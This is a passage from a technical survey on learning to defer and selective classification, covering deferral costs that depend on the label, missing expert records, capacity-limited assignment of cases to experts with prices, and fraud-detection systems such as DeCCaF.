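The difference rule gives the right target to predict. For the two trained scores here, which use a numerical representation of the question and the answer, switching the target from correctness to the difference added 1.3 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks and had no real effect on MMLU. For a second pair of scores, which used only the probabilities of the words in the answer, the same switch changed results by −0.01 to +0.58 points.

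Plain confidence is nevertheless hard to beat. It came first on two of the five benchmarks and was within 0.7 points of the best score on the other three, though the comparison slightly favors it because the column reports the best of five scores, chosen after the results were known. A confidence score needs no training, so it cannot overfit. A trained comparison can learn only from examples where exactly one of the two models is right, and these are often a minority.

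Bouchard also simulated confidence scores that predicted the current model's correctness equally well (AUROC 0.90) but differed in how much of this predictive power came from difficulty shared with other models. As the shared part grew, deferral became less useful on every benchmark. In cascades of up to three models on MATH, the average gain over random deferral at the first step fell from 3.9 points to −1.1. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) gives an example of shared difficulty, with a small and a large model both grading answers. The more the small model's grades for an answer varied, the more the large model's tended to vary (a correlation of 0.42). The paper tried three ways of using this variation to bring in the large model and recommends none of them.

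It is harder to gain from deferring to a model that is weaker overall, but deferral can still help if there are recognisable inputs on which that model is better. In *System Switch* (2026), a trained fast model deferred to a slower, less accurate reasoning model. Deferring by confidence beat deferring at random, but the pair did not beat the fast model alone at any deferral rate. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a chain of three models, strongest first, to check texts for false statements. For three types of error, accuracy peaked when the first model passed on 20 to 30 per cent of the texts, and declined when it passed on more. For another type, any deferral made the results worse. Beating random deferral is therefore a weak test, because not deferring may be better still.

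Deferral compares two confidences, so miscalibration can change its ranking even when it leaves a selective classifier's ranking unchanged. Suppose the classifier errs on 40 per cent of one group of payments and 20 per cent of another, and the analysts err on 25 and 10 per cent. The analysts' advantages are 15 and 10 points, so the first group should go to them first. If the classifier reports half its true risk, its own ranking does not change, but the advantages appear to be −5 and 0 points, and the order flips. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) ranked inputs by the difference in confidence between Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Calibrating both models first improved the trade-off between accuracy and the use of the small model on all five datasets tested. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) also decides using confidence estimates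 for both models.

Researchers often compare a rule with a hindsight rule, an imaginary one that picks a model with a correct answer whenever there is one. This comparison makes the possible gains look larger than they are. For systems that choose among many language models, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that the best real rules score a few points above the best single model, and the hindsight rule scores roughly twenty points above the best real rules. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that 21 real rules scored close together and well below the hindsight rule on five benchmarks. In *LLMRouterBench* (2026), several recent rules, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

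Some of that distance may be due to poor learning, but no rule could eliminate all of it. In the four-group example, if the classifier and expert 1 make their mistakes independently within each group, both are wrong on only 5.1 per cent of inputs. The best possible rule still errs on 13.75 per cent, because it can only use an input's group to choose between them.

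## Costs that depend on the true label

Mao and colleagues give two reasons for setting selective classification aside, one of which is that the cost of deferring depends on the true label y. When a bank forwards a payment to an analyst, it does not yet know whether the payment is fraudulent, so it does not know what forwarding it will cost. How serious this is depends on which cost is meant, because the term is used for three different quantities.

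| Cost | Example | What takes care of it |
|---|---|---|
| unequal costs for the classifier's mistakes | a missed fraud costs 10, a blocked honest payment costs 1 | r(x), computed with these costs |
| constant fee for deferring | every review costs 0.22 | Chow's rejection cost ε |
| deferral cost c(x, y) that varies with the label | analysts miss 5% of frauds but block 30% of honest payments | the average of c(x, y) over the posterior |

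*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) proves that Chow's rule holds for any loss, so the rule covers the first two together. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states that with two labels, the 0-1 loss and a fee c for rejecting, the system rejects when the probability p of the positive class is between c and 1 − c. This interval is symmetric around one half because the classifier is equally unsure at p and 1 − p.

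The third cost arises when an expert's answer counts. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) argue in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* that a constant cost leaves out the expert's quality.

### Averaging over the label

The system has to make the same choice for every payment that looks like x, whatever its label turns out to be. What matters is therefore the average deferral cost at x:

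c̄(x) = sum over all labels y of p(y|x) · c(x, y)

If the expert's answer can vary, c(x, y) is itself an average over the possible answers. The system risk becomes

E[ r(x) · g(x) + c̄(x) · (1 − g(x)) ]

and the best rule defers wherever r(x) is greater than c̄(x). Mozannar and Sontag have a more general version, in which each possible label and deferral itself are separate actions with their own costs. The best action is the one with the lowest expected cost given x.

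When the cost is a fee plus the expert's loss, c̄(x) equals r_e(x) + β, which gives the difference rule from the previous section. That rule already averages over the unknown label, so dependence on y alone does not break the method.

It does break the ranking by confidence, however. Take the analysts from the table, with a fee of 0.22 and a cost of 1 for any mistake. If p is the probability of fraud,

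c̄ = 0.22 + 0.05 · p + 0.30 · (1 − p) = 0.52 − 0.25 · p

| Probability of fraud | Classifier's expected error | Cost of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | classifier |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.395 | defer |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.37 | defer |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.345 | classifier |

A classifier that gives one payment a 0.4 probability of fraud and another 0.6 is equally confident about both and has the same expected error on each. Only the second should go to the analysts, because they are good at recognising fraud and bad at clearing honest customers. Any threshold on confidence defers both payments or neither. If the two are equally common, deferring only the second has an average cost of 0.385, compared with 0.395 for deferring both and 0.40 for deferring neither. The difference is modest here, but no improvement in the classifier's confidence score can remove it.

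This is simple to fix when there are two labels. The cost of deferring is a straight line in p, while the classifier's error rises to one half and then falls, so deferring is worthwhile only when p is between 0.416 and 0.64. The bank therefore needs a separate confidence threshold for each verdict, accepting "honest" at 0.584 or more and "fraudulent" at 0.64 or more. Fumera and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for each class to correct bad probability estimates, but here they are necessary even when the estimates are perfect.

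With more labels, the system needs the whole posterior. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) simulates experts who know only some of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, including one who knows frogs, horses, ships and trucks. A right answer from an expert costs 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05, and a wrong one costs 1. If this expert were always right on those four categories and always wrong on the rest, a classifier that gave frog and horse a probability of 0.5 each should defer, at a cost of about 0.05. A classifier that gave cat and dog 0.5 each would have the same confidence but should guess, because guessing has an expected cost of 0.5 and deferring costs 1.

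### What the system has to estimate

If the cost depends only on the label, a calibrated posterior and one number per label for the expert are enough to compute its average. The bank could estimate the analysts' 5 per cent from 200 past frauds with a standard error of about 1.5 points. But the posterior probabilities themselves now have to be accurate. A network that reports a fraud probability of 0.45 when the true one is 0.40 would send that payment to the analysts by mistake. The same error would not affect a selective classifier with a coverage floor, as long as the payments stayed in order.

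If the cost also depends on the input, even a perfect posterior is not enough to decide whether to defer. Suppose the analysts miss 40 per cent of frauds at a new kind of online shop, and a payment there has a fraud probability of 0.6. Deferring it costs 0.22 + 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.58, so the classifier should keep it, although it should defer an ordinary payment with the same probability. Both payments have the same p(y|x), so the bank also has to learn how its analysts behave on different inputs. This requires past cases with both a true label and an analyst's decision. Mozannar and Sontag assume that such triples of input, label and expert decision are available for most of their paper.

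Each triple gives a realised cost of 0.22 if the analyst was right and 1.22 if not. A model trained to predict this cost from x estimates c̄(x) directly, without separate estimates of the posterior and the analysts' error rates. The system therefore needs the true label y during training, but not when it decides whether to defer.

*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves that the optimal rule cannot be recovered from records of only whether deferring would have been the better choice in each past case. Training a classifier on those verdicts can therefore give the wrong rule. Suppose that, of ten payments that look alike, the existing classifier gets seven right and the analysts get all ten right. With a fee of 0.22 per deferral and a loss of 1 per error, deferring is the worse choice for seven payments and the better choice for three,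 so the majority verdict is to keep such payments. But deferring all ten wastes 0.22 on each of the seven and saves 0.78 on each of the three, for a net saving of 0.80.

### When labels or expert decisions are missing

Complete triples are often scarce, and records can be incomplete for reasons related to the decision itself. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system in which a language model's accepted answers bring no feedback on whether they were correct, so labels come only from completed expert reviews.

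A bank might have the opposite problem and learn whether a payment was fraudulent only if the payment goes through. For example, the analysts described above might review 1,000 similar payments, each with a fraud probability of 0.6.

| | Analysts pass | Analysts block |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 30 | 570 |
| Honest | 280 | 120 |

The analysts make 150 mistakes, an error rate of 15 per cent. The bank has labels for only the 310 passed payments, which contain 30 mistakes, so it would estimate 9.7 per cent. Its estimates by class would be far worse, because every labelled fraud is one the analysts missed and every labelled honest payment is one they passed. The bank would conclude that analysts miss 100 per cent of frauds and block no honest payments, when they actually miss 5 per cent of frauds and block 30 per cent of honest payments. More data of the same kind would make the bank more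 confident in these estimates without correcting them.

One remedy is for the bank to phone a random tenth of the customers whose payments it blocked and count each answer ten times, a method called inverse-probability weighting. On average, the bank would find 12 wrongly blocked payments, representing 120, and the estimated error rate would be correct at 15 per cent. The estimate would also be noisier, because the number found would typically vary by about three, which moves the estimate by about three percentage points.

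*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) offers a way to reduce noise when one expert's outcomes are always on record and those of a more expensive option are not. The paper splits the expensive option's error rate in two:

P(option wrong) = P(reference wrong) · P(option wrong | reference wrong) + P(reference right) · P(option wrong | reference right)

The complete records supply the reference expert's error rate, so only the two conditional rates depend on incomplete data. This helps most if those two rates are stable across inputs.

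Expert decisions can be missing too, usually because the expert never saw the case. If only x determined which cases the expert saw, the recorded cases are still representative at each x, though some inputs may have none. The problem is worse when someone selected the cases using unrecorded information. Suppose that half of the payments in a group are easy and half are hard, and that analysts have an error rate of 5 per cent on the easy ones and 35 per cent on the hard ones. A clerk glances at each payment and forwards 80 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones. The recorded error rate is 11 per cent, but it would be 20 per cent if the analysts saw every payment.

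Reweighting cannot correct this, because the records show only that the clerk forwarded half of the group. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) addresses the same problem in records of human decisions by replacing the single estimate with a range. It assumes a limit, set by a factor Γ, on how much unrecorded information changes the chance of each decision. If Γ applies to the odds and equals 4, the analysts' error rate in this example could be between about 7 and 27.5 per cent. That range may be too wide to settle whether to defer, and the data cannot show what Γ should be.

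Another approach is to estimate the missing expert annotations with a model. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues do this with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the annotations and refitting the model to them. This sort of method would also fail on the clerk's payments, unless the model represented how the clerk chose.

### Experts who change with the rule

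Even complete records describe how experts behaved before the system went into use. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding predictions partly undid the harm from inaccurate AI advice, but clinicians still missed more conditions than they did with no AI. This contradicts the common assumption that clinicians decide as they would without AI when the system withholds its prediction. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that there was nothing to find. The effect appeared only among clinicians without previous experience of AI.

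The mix of cases also matters. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of choosing which cases to defer: the classifier's confidence, a comparison of confidences, and a rule trained jointly with the classifier. They tested these on chest X-rays, where 3.2 per cent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. All three methods deferred images of collapsed lungs far more often than images from the common class. When the classifier answered 90 per cent of the images, the methods deferred 38 to 48 per cent of those showing a collapsed lung.

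Deferring more of a rare class can be the right policy, as it is for the bank when its analysts are good at spotting fraud. On the X-rays, it also makes the cases sent to the doctor more balanced than the original stream, with roughly 12 to 16 per cent collapsed lungs if the test images have the same mix as the training images. But it can also make one class dominate the deferred cases. When Pesenti and colleagues removed most of one class from the training data for a set of tweets, that class's share of the deferred tweets rose from about half to about 90 per cent.

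Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people each to sort 150 deferred galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. People who saw a very uneven mix were less accurate on the more common class, whichever class that was. This differs from the well-known tendency to overlook rare targets. Their preferred explanation, based on exploratory analyses, is that people expect a more even mix and start to doubt a long run of identical answers. The participants were not specialists, so the size of the effect may differ for radiologists or fraud analysts.

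If it does carry over, c(x, y) is no longer a fixed function, because the cost of deferring one input depends on which others the system defers. So the bank cannot compute c̄(x) once and then apply a threshold. It would have to defer, measure the analysts again, and adjust.

### When every class counts equally

The same circularity appears in plain abstention if the goal is a low class-balanced error. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, minimise the average error rate on accepted inputs across K groups of labels, plus a constant cost c for each rejection. Their optimal rule, rearranged, rejects x when

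sum over y of p(y|x) / α_y − max over y of p(y|x) / α_y > c + sum over y of μ_y · p(y|x)

The left side is the classifier's expected loss when a mistake on label y has cost 1/α_y. The right side is a constant cost plus the posterior average of a label-dependent cost. All three kinds of cost therefore appear, although the original problem had only a constant one.

The weights α and μ depend on what the system accepts. For each group, α is K times the share of all inputs that belong to the group and are accepted. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that μ is the group's error rate on accepted inputs divided by α. Suppose that 72 per cent of all inputs are accepted and belong to a common group, with an error rate of 5 per cent, and another 8 per cent are accepted and belong to a rare group, with an error rate of 40 per cent.

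| Group | α | Cost of a mistake, 1/α | Extra cost of rejecting, μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1.44 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Rare | 0.16 | 6.25 | 2.50 |

Rejecting an input from the rare group carries a large penalty because it leaves fewer inputs over which to average that group's mistakes. Chow's rule does not account for this. It tends to reject inputs from rare classes, on which networks are less confident, and the few it keeps have a high error rate. When there are two labels, each in its own group, the optimal rule again reduces to one constant threshold per class.

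To find the weights, Narasimhan and colleagues try a range of values for μ. For each, they guess α, apply the rule, recompute α from what the rule accepted, and repeat. The method needs only the probabilities from a trained network. They tested it on versions of three image datasets in which some classes had very few training examples, and treated classes with 20 or fewer examples as rare. The table gives the area under the curve of balanced error against rejection rate, averaged over five trials (lower is better).

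| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.509 | 0.409 | 0.131 |
| Chow's rule, network retrained for balanced error | 0.359 | 0.213 | 0.111 |
| Chow's rule, network retrained for the worst group | 0.325 | 0.197 | 0.110 |
| New rule, original network | 0.292 | 0.205 | 0.108 |

Retraining the network while keeping Chow's rule therefore achieves much of the same improvement as the new rule. The new rule clearly beats this approach only on CIFAR-100, though it avoids the retraining. Chow's rule still had the lowest ordinary error, as the theory predicts. No one answers the rejected images in any of these tests, so the tests provide no evidence about an expert's weaknesses on rare classes.

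### A benchmark with a rare and costly class

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* studies a problem closer to the bank's. It uses 15 data sets from areas such as finance, medicine and industry, in which the rare class makes up 0.17 to 30 per cent of cases. It runs seven types of classifier on each data set, with three calibration settings and ten random seeds, for a total of 3,150 runs.

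The system returns a set of plausible labels that should contain the true one 90 per cent of the time. It acts if the set has one label and defers otherwise. The usual method sets one threshold for both classes, and can meet the 90 per cent target almost entirely by covering the common class. On average, its sets contained the true label in only 30.5 per cent of rare-class cases. For truck failures, with gradient-boosted models, the figure was below 1 per cent. Setting a threshold for each class raised the rare-class average to 92.2 per cent, but also increased deferral from 12.5 to 38.3 per cent of cases.

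With two labels, this rule defers whenever p is between two cut-offs, as does the best rule for the bank's analysts. But the benchmark's cut-offs are set to meet a target for each class, while the bank would set its own by comparing costs.

For a fallible reviewer, the benchmark also defines the deferral cost as the review fee plus the reviewer's error rate times the cost of the mistake. This cost varies with the label even if the reviewer is equally accurate on both classes. With a fee of 0.5, an error rate of 10 per cent, and costs of 10 for a missed positive and 1 for a false alarm, deferring costs 1.5 for a positive and 0.6 for a negative. But the main cost results assume a perfect reviewer, so the deferral cost is again a constant fee. The paper reports that the savings last as long as the reviewer's error rate is below 18 per cent.

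At a fee of 0.5, a cost-controlled version of the rule had an average cost of 0.313 per case, compared with 0.510 for a classifier that answered every case using a threshold tuned to the costs. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary table. The table lists a cost of 0.340 for the classifier that never defers, although the review fee cannot affect that classifier's cost. It also lists a cost of 0.021 for the cost-controlled rule while deferring 71.9 per cent of cases, but at a fee of 0.5 the reviews alone would cost 0.36. The finding about the rare class is better supported than the size of the savings.

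### When the rare thing is an expert

A deferring system can also be imbalanced across experts. If one expert is the best choice for most inputs, a trained rule may learn to use it for all of them. Cortes and colleagues point out that the usual corrections for rare classes do not address this, because they adjust for how often each label occurs, and an expert's strengths may be unrelated to the labels. In their language-model experiment, for example, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question does not determine which model does best.

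MILD first averages each expert's cost over the label given x, as in c̄(x). It then trains a router that scores every expert, and divides the score differences by a margin for the right expert. In theory, the margin should grow with the cube root of how often that expert is the right choice. If one expert is right for 82 per cent of inputs and another for 5 per cent, the first expert's margin is about 2.5 times the second's, other things being equal. The smaller margin increases the training loss when the router overlooks the rarer expert.

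MILD had an error rate of 2.5 per cent on photographs of house numbers, compared with 4.7 per cent for TDEF, an earlier method. The experts in this test were simulated and perfect on their own categories, with a 70-20-10 split among them. With the three Qwen models and no fees, the two methods' average losses were nearly equal, at 0.425 and 0.438. Fees made the difference larger. TDEF sent every question to the smallest model and had a loss of 0.928, while MILD sent 18 per cent to the largest and had a loss of 0.813. Methods designed for rare classes had losses between 0.915 and 0.942.

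The fees in this test are so high that the comparison is odd. A loss of 0.928 with a fee of 0.1 implies that the smallest model got about 83 per cent of the questions wrong. Random guessing among four options, with no fee, would have a loss of 0.75 and beat both methods.

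## Several experts: from one threshold to an assignment

A system with several experts has to decide whether the classifier should answer an input and, if not, which expert should. Coverage and selective risk depend only on the first decision. In the example with four groups, suppose the classifier answers A and B and defers C and D. Coverage is then 50 per cent and selective risk is 6 per cent, whichever experts get the deferred inputs.

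| Group C goes to | Group D goes to | System error |
|---|---|---|
| expert 1 | expert 2 | 6.75% |
| expert 2 | expert 2 | 10.5% |
| expert 1 | expert 1 | 15.5% |
| expert 2 | expert 1 | 19.25% |

The worst assignment makes almost three times as many mistakes as the best and is barely better than having no experts (20.5 per cent). Improving the classifier's confidence score would not help, because the classifier accepts the same inputs in every row.

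### The cheapest answer for each input

If nobody's time is limited, the best choice for each input is whoever has the lowest expected cost. Number the experts from 1 to J and let c̄_j(x) be the average cost of deferring x to expert j, fee included. The classifier is option 0, with c̄_0(x) = r(x). The rule is

send x to the j from 0 to J with the smallest c̄_j(x)

In the example, this also moves group B to expert 1, who gets 8 per cent of it wrong, compared with 10 per cent for the classifier. The system error falls to 6.25 per cent.

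The presence of several experts was Mao and colleagues' second reason for setting selective classification aside. They are right that a yes-or-no selection function cannot name a recipient. But the system can first find the cheapest expert for x and then compare only that expert with the classifier, using the score

r(x) − min over experts j of c̄_j(x)

Without fees, groups A to D score −3, 2, 25 and 30 points. If the system may defer at most half of its inputs, it defers those with the highest scores, C and D, just as it would with a single expert. So a single threshold still works with any number of experts, as long as the only limit is on their combined workload.

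Estimating the experts' error rates gets harder as the team grows. Suppose ten analysts all err on 20 per cent of a certain kind of payment, and the bank estimates each one's error rate from 100 past cases. Each estimate is typically off by 4 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 14 per cent on average, so the bank will think it has found a specialist. It may then send that analyst payments that it should have left to a classifier that errs on only 17 per cent of them.

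The rule also ignores how much work each expert gets. If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, the rule sends that analyst every payment.

### A price for each expert's time

Now let expert j take at most a fraction b_j of all inputs. Write π_j(x) for the probability that the system sends x to option j. The task is to

minimise E[ sum over j of π_j(x) · c̄_j(x) ] subject to E[ π_j(x) ] ≤ b_j for each expert

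The limits tie the inputs together, because a place that one input takes is no longer free for another. A standard device, the Lagrange multiplier, unties them. Charge a price λ_j, zero or more, for each input that expert j takes, and add λ_j · (E[π_j(x)] − b_j) to the objective for every expert. The total becomes

E[ sum over j of π_j(x) · (c̄_j(x) + λ_j) ] − sum over j of λ_j · b_j

with λ_0 = 0 for the classifier, whose capacity has no limit. For fixed prices, the last term is a constant, so the system can again decide each input separately:

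send x to the j with the smallest c̄_j(x) + λ_j

The prices are correct if the resulting assignment respects every limit and every expert with time to spare has a price of zero. Prices then add exactly the sum of λ_j · b_j to the cost of this assignment, and at most that much to the cost of any other assignment within the limits. The total with prices is at least as high for any other such assignment, so its cost without them cannot be lower.

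*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) derives the same form of rule for agents that must each handle a fixed share of the tasks. With two agents, the rule reduces to a threshold on the difference between their expected rewards, equal to the difference between their prices. Deferral to one expert is a two-agent case in which the classifier's price is zero, so the expert's price is the earlier threshold on the deferral advantage.

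With more experts, each pair of options has its own threshold. Expert i is preferable to expert j when c̄_j(x) − c̄_i(x) is greater than λ_i − λ_j. A classifier and nine analysts make 45 pairs, but nine values of λ, one per analyst, determine all the thresholds.

The table shows how the prices work in the four-group example, without fees. Prices are in percentage points of error. Where a range of prices would work, the table gives one of them.

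| Limit for expert 1 | Limit for expert 2 | Price of expert 1 | Price of expert 2 | Who answers group C | System error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | 0 | expert 1 | 6.25% |
| 25% | 25% | 5 | 0 | expert 1 | 6.75% |
| 12.5% | 25% | 25 | 20 | half expert 1, half classifier | 9.875% |
| 12.5% | 50% | 15 | 0 | half expert 1, half expert 2 | 8.625% |

In the third row, expert 2 is busy with group D, so half of group C goes to the classifier, which errs on 30 per cent of it. One more place with expert 1 would save 0.25 of a mistake, which is expert 1's price. In the fourth row, expert 2 has time to take that half of C and errs on 20 per cent of it. The price of expert 1 drops to 0.15, although expert 1 has not changed. An expert's price therefore depends on which other experts are available and on the mix of inputs, so the bank cannot set it once and keep it fixed.

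Group C is tied in the last two rows, so the system has to split it, just as it would split a tied group under a coverage floor.

### Learning the prices as cases arrive

Wu and colleagues estimate the prices while the system runs. Each agent has a counter, which they call a virtual queue. If an agent's target share is α, its counter goes up by 1 − α when it gets a task and down by α when it does not, but never below zero. The system picks the agent with the highest score, which is its estimated accuracy minus η times its counter, so an agent that has had more than its share temporarily scores lower.

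In one simulation, Wu and colleagues could calculate the correct difference between two agents' prices. It was 0.481, and the counters gave an average of 0.471 over the last 500 of 5,000 tasks. But the individual steps are large because they set η to 0.5. For an agent with a target of 20 per cent, each task it receives raises its price by 40 points of accuracy, and each task that goes elsewhere lowers it by up to 10. They prove that the average loss per task, compared with the best rule, is at most η plus an amount due to imperfect estimates of accuracy. At η = 0.5 this allows half a mistake per task, so the guarantee is weak. Smaller values of η reduced the error in their tests but led to larger temporary departures from the targets.

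The tests used eight data sets, with two agents in each. Compared with random assignment at the same shares, the learned rules lowered the error rate by 0.6 to 10.7 points. The clearest success was on tissue images, where two tumour classifiers from different hospitals each had an error rate of 31 per cent. When the learned rule assigned half the images to each classifier, the combined error rate was about 23 per cent.

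Random assignment is a lenient comparison, however, because the fixed shares force the system to use a weak agent. On bank-marketing data, one agent was right 91 per cent of the time and the other 53 per cent, so an equal random split would be wrong 28 per cent of the time. Even the largest reduction for any split on those data, 10.7 points, would leave an error rate of 17 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the better agent alone. If the limits are ceilings instead of quotas, the system does not have to use the weak agent. Wu and colleagues also tested a version with an additional agent that has no limit and no price, which is closer to a bank whose classifier can take any payment the analysts do not.

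### Why the best free expert can be the wrong choice

A system that places no value on saving experts' time for later cases might give each case to the best expert still available. Suppose a senior analyst can take one more case today and a junior analyst can take several. A routine case arrives first, followed by a difficult one.

| | Senior's error rate | Junior's error rate | Senior's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
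| Routine case | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Difficult case | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

The senior analyst is better at the routine case and gets it. The difficult case then has to go to the junior analyst, and the two error rates add up to 55 points. If the junior analyst instead takes the routine case and the senior takes the difficult one, the total is 20.

Any price between 5 and 40 points for the senior's time gives the right answer case by case. At 20 points, the senior's cost is 25 for the routine case, more than the junior's 10, and 30 for the difficult case, less than the junior's 50. Choosing case by case without a price fails. Even a good price is a forecast, though, and if the difficult case never arrives, the bank has reserved the senior analyst's time for nothing.

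A bank that can wait for a batch of cases does not need a forecast. It can enter every case and every expert in a table of expected costs and find the complete assignment with the lowest total. Wu and colleagues did this with batches of 100 tasks and got modest but consistent improvements over immediate assignment. Very large batches were worse, because the system learned nothing about its agents until it finished a batch.

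### Fraud alerts and nine simulated analysts

The fullest attempt to put these pieces together is DeCCaF, a system from the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built it for teams whose past cases each carry only one analyst's decision. Earlier methods generally assumed that every expert had judged every training case, which would make the training data for a team of nine about nine times as expensive. (DeSalvo and colleagues reduce that expense in another way, by choosing which expert decisions to buy during training. They matched the usual accuracy with fewer than 40 per cent of the queries.)

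DeCCaF has three parts:

- A classifier estimates the probability of fraud.
- A model of human expertise takes a case and an analyst's number and estimates the probability that this analyst would decide the case correctly. A single model covers the whole team, so it can use what all the analysts have in common and still learn their differences.
- An assigner takes a batch of cases, such as a day's alerts, and looks for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions. Each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and each analyst gets a set number of cases.

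The limits enter only in the third part, so if an analyst is ill, the bank changes one number and does not retrain anything. Alves and colleagues also train the classifier on all cases, not just those it is likely to keep, because a classifier specialised in its own share would do badly on the absent analyst's cases.

The assigner uses constraint programming, a general method for searching through combinations under fixed rules. Alves and colleagues warn that solution times can grow exponentially, but they saw no significant improvement from searching for more than 60 seconds. That growth is avoidable under the limits they describe, because when each case takes up one place and costs add up, the task is a transportation problem, which network-flow methods solve exactly and quickly. Wu and colleagues use a network-flow method for their batches. Constraint programming becomes worthwhile when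 there are further rules, such as requiring the same analyst to handle related cases.

DeCCaF also has a flaw in how it handles unequal costs. It weights each training case by the cost of getting it wrong, so its models estimate what share of the cost at stake a decision-maker would avoid. These shares are enough to choose between analysts for one case, but the assigner adds them across cases with different amounts at stake. If a missed fraud costs 1 and a wrong rejection 0.057, a case with a 30 per cent chance of fraud has 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.057 = 0.34 at stake, and one with a 5 per cent chance has 0.10. Raising the share avoided by ten points is worth over three times as much on the first case, yet the published objective counts both improvements equally. Multiplying each share by the amount at stake would correct this.

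The tests used a public set of a million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones. In this set, 1.1 per cent of the applications were fraudulent. A first model raised alerts, and only these went to DeCCaF. Alves and colleagues combined two alert thresholds with three cost ratios to make six scenarios, and generated a team of nine artificial analysts for each. An analyst's chance of error depended on the application's details and the first model's score. The training data had about 2,900 decisions per analyst.

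The main alternative to DeCCaF, a one-versus-all method, trains a separate model for each analyst and gives each case to the best analyst still available. The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counting as 1. The last column gives the share of 25 test runs in which DeCCaF had a lower cost than this method.

| Honest applications flagged | Missed fraud ÷ wrong rejection | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-versus-all | DeCCaF | Runs won |
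|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 52% |
| 5% | 18 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 | 76% |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 96% |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 84% |
| 15% | 18 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 100% |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 96% |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4 per cent. The rounded figures in the table give reductions of 6 to 15 per cent compared with one-versus-all. In the first scenario, DeCCaF did not reliably beat even random assignment.

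The DeCCaF paper attributes the method's advantage to modelling the team jointly. But DeCCaF differs from its rival in two ways, the shared model and the assignment of whole batches, and the experiment does not separate them. The shared model was not much better than the rival at ranking the analysts' right and wrong decisions. In the two scenarios with the most extreme cost ratio, both methods ranked these decisions worse than chance, yet DeCCaF's largest gain, 15 per cent, came in one of them. Better assignment may therefore account for much of the gain. A run with DeCCaF's shared model and the rival's way of assigning cases would have shown whether it does.

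The setting also favours methods that sort cases well. Alves and colleagues limited the classifier to about a tenth of the alerts so that the test would depend on how well each method modelled the analysts, although they say the classifier's capacity is practically unlimited in real use.

Artificial analysts are also easier to learn about than real ones. Their errors follow a fixed formula, and they do not tire, learn or react to the alerts they receive. In the training data, each alert was assigned to an analyst at random, so hard cases did not go systematically to the best analysts. Once a bank starts using a system like DeCCaF, the alerts in its new records are no longer assigned at random, because the system decides which analyst reviews each one.

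Alves and colleagues point out that assigning cases by skill can also distort analysts' performance evaluations, which banks carry out routinely. The system may give the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, whose error rate then rises. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases from time to time, which would make the evaluations comparable and provide sound data for retraining.

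### Queues, absences and fatigue

A fixed daily limit is a crude description of how busy someone is. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, deferred questions join a queue, and each question costs something for every round it waits. The system defers a language model's answer when

(cost of a wrong answer) × P(answer wrong) > (fee) + (expected rise in future costs from a longer queue)

The right side is again the penalty for deferring, but it now changes with the length of the queue. In the main experiments, the penalties are 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the experts finish a review in 35 per cent of rounds. In the last round, the penalty for deferring is 0.25 + (0.03/0.35) · (q + 0.65), where q is the number of questions waiting. With an empty queue, the system should defer answers that are less than 69 per cent likely to be right. With four questions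 waiting, the cut-off falls to 35 per cent, so the system may still give an answer that is probably wrong.

Only reviewed answers bring feedback, so a system that stops deferring answers at a given confidence level too early gets no more feedback on them and can't correct the mistake. The proposed algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough reviews. In tests with two Qwen models on two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical questions, a less cautious variant of KL-PBD had the lowest excess cost every time. Treating the model's confidence as its probability of being correct worked about as well as KL-PBD on mathematics. On the medical questions, where confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy, this method had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best variant.

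This model has a single queue, and its experts are always right, so it does not matter who answers. A bank with fallible analysts would need a penalty for adding a case to each analyst's queue, as well as an estimate of each analyst's errors.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* covers the case where the set of available experts changes over time. In each round, the system either predicts a label itself or defers to one of the experts available. Leaving out an absent expert is like assigning an infinite penalty to choosing that expert. The system then receives feedback only on whether the chosen answer was correct, so it sometimes picks an option at random to gather information about the others.

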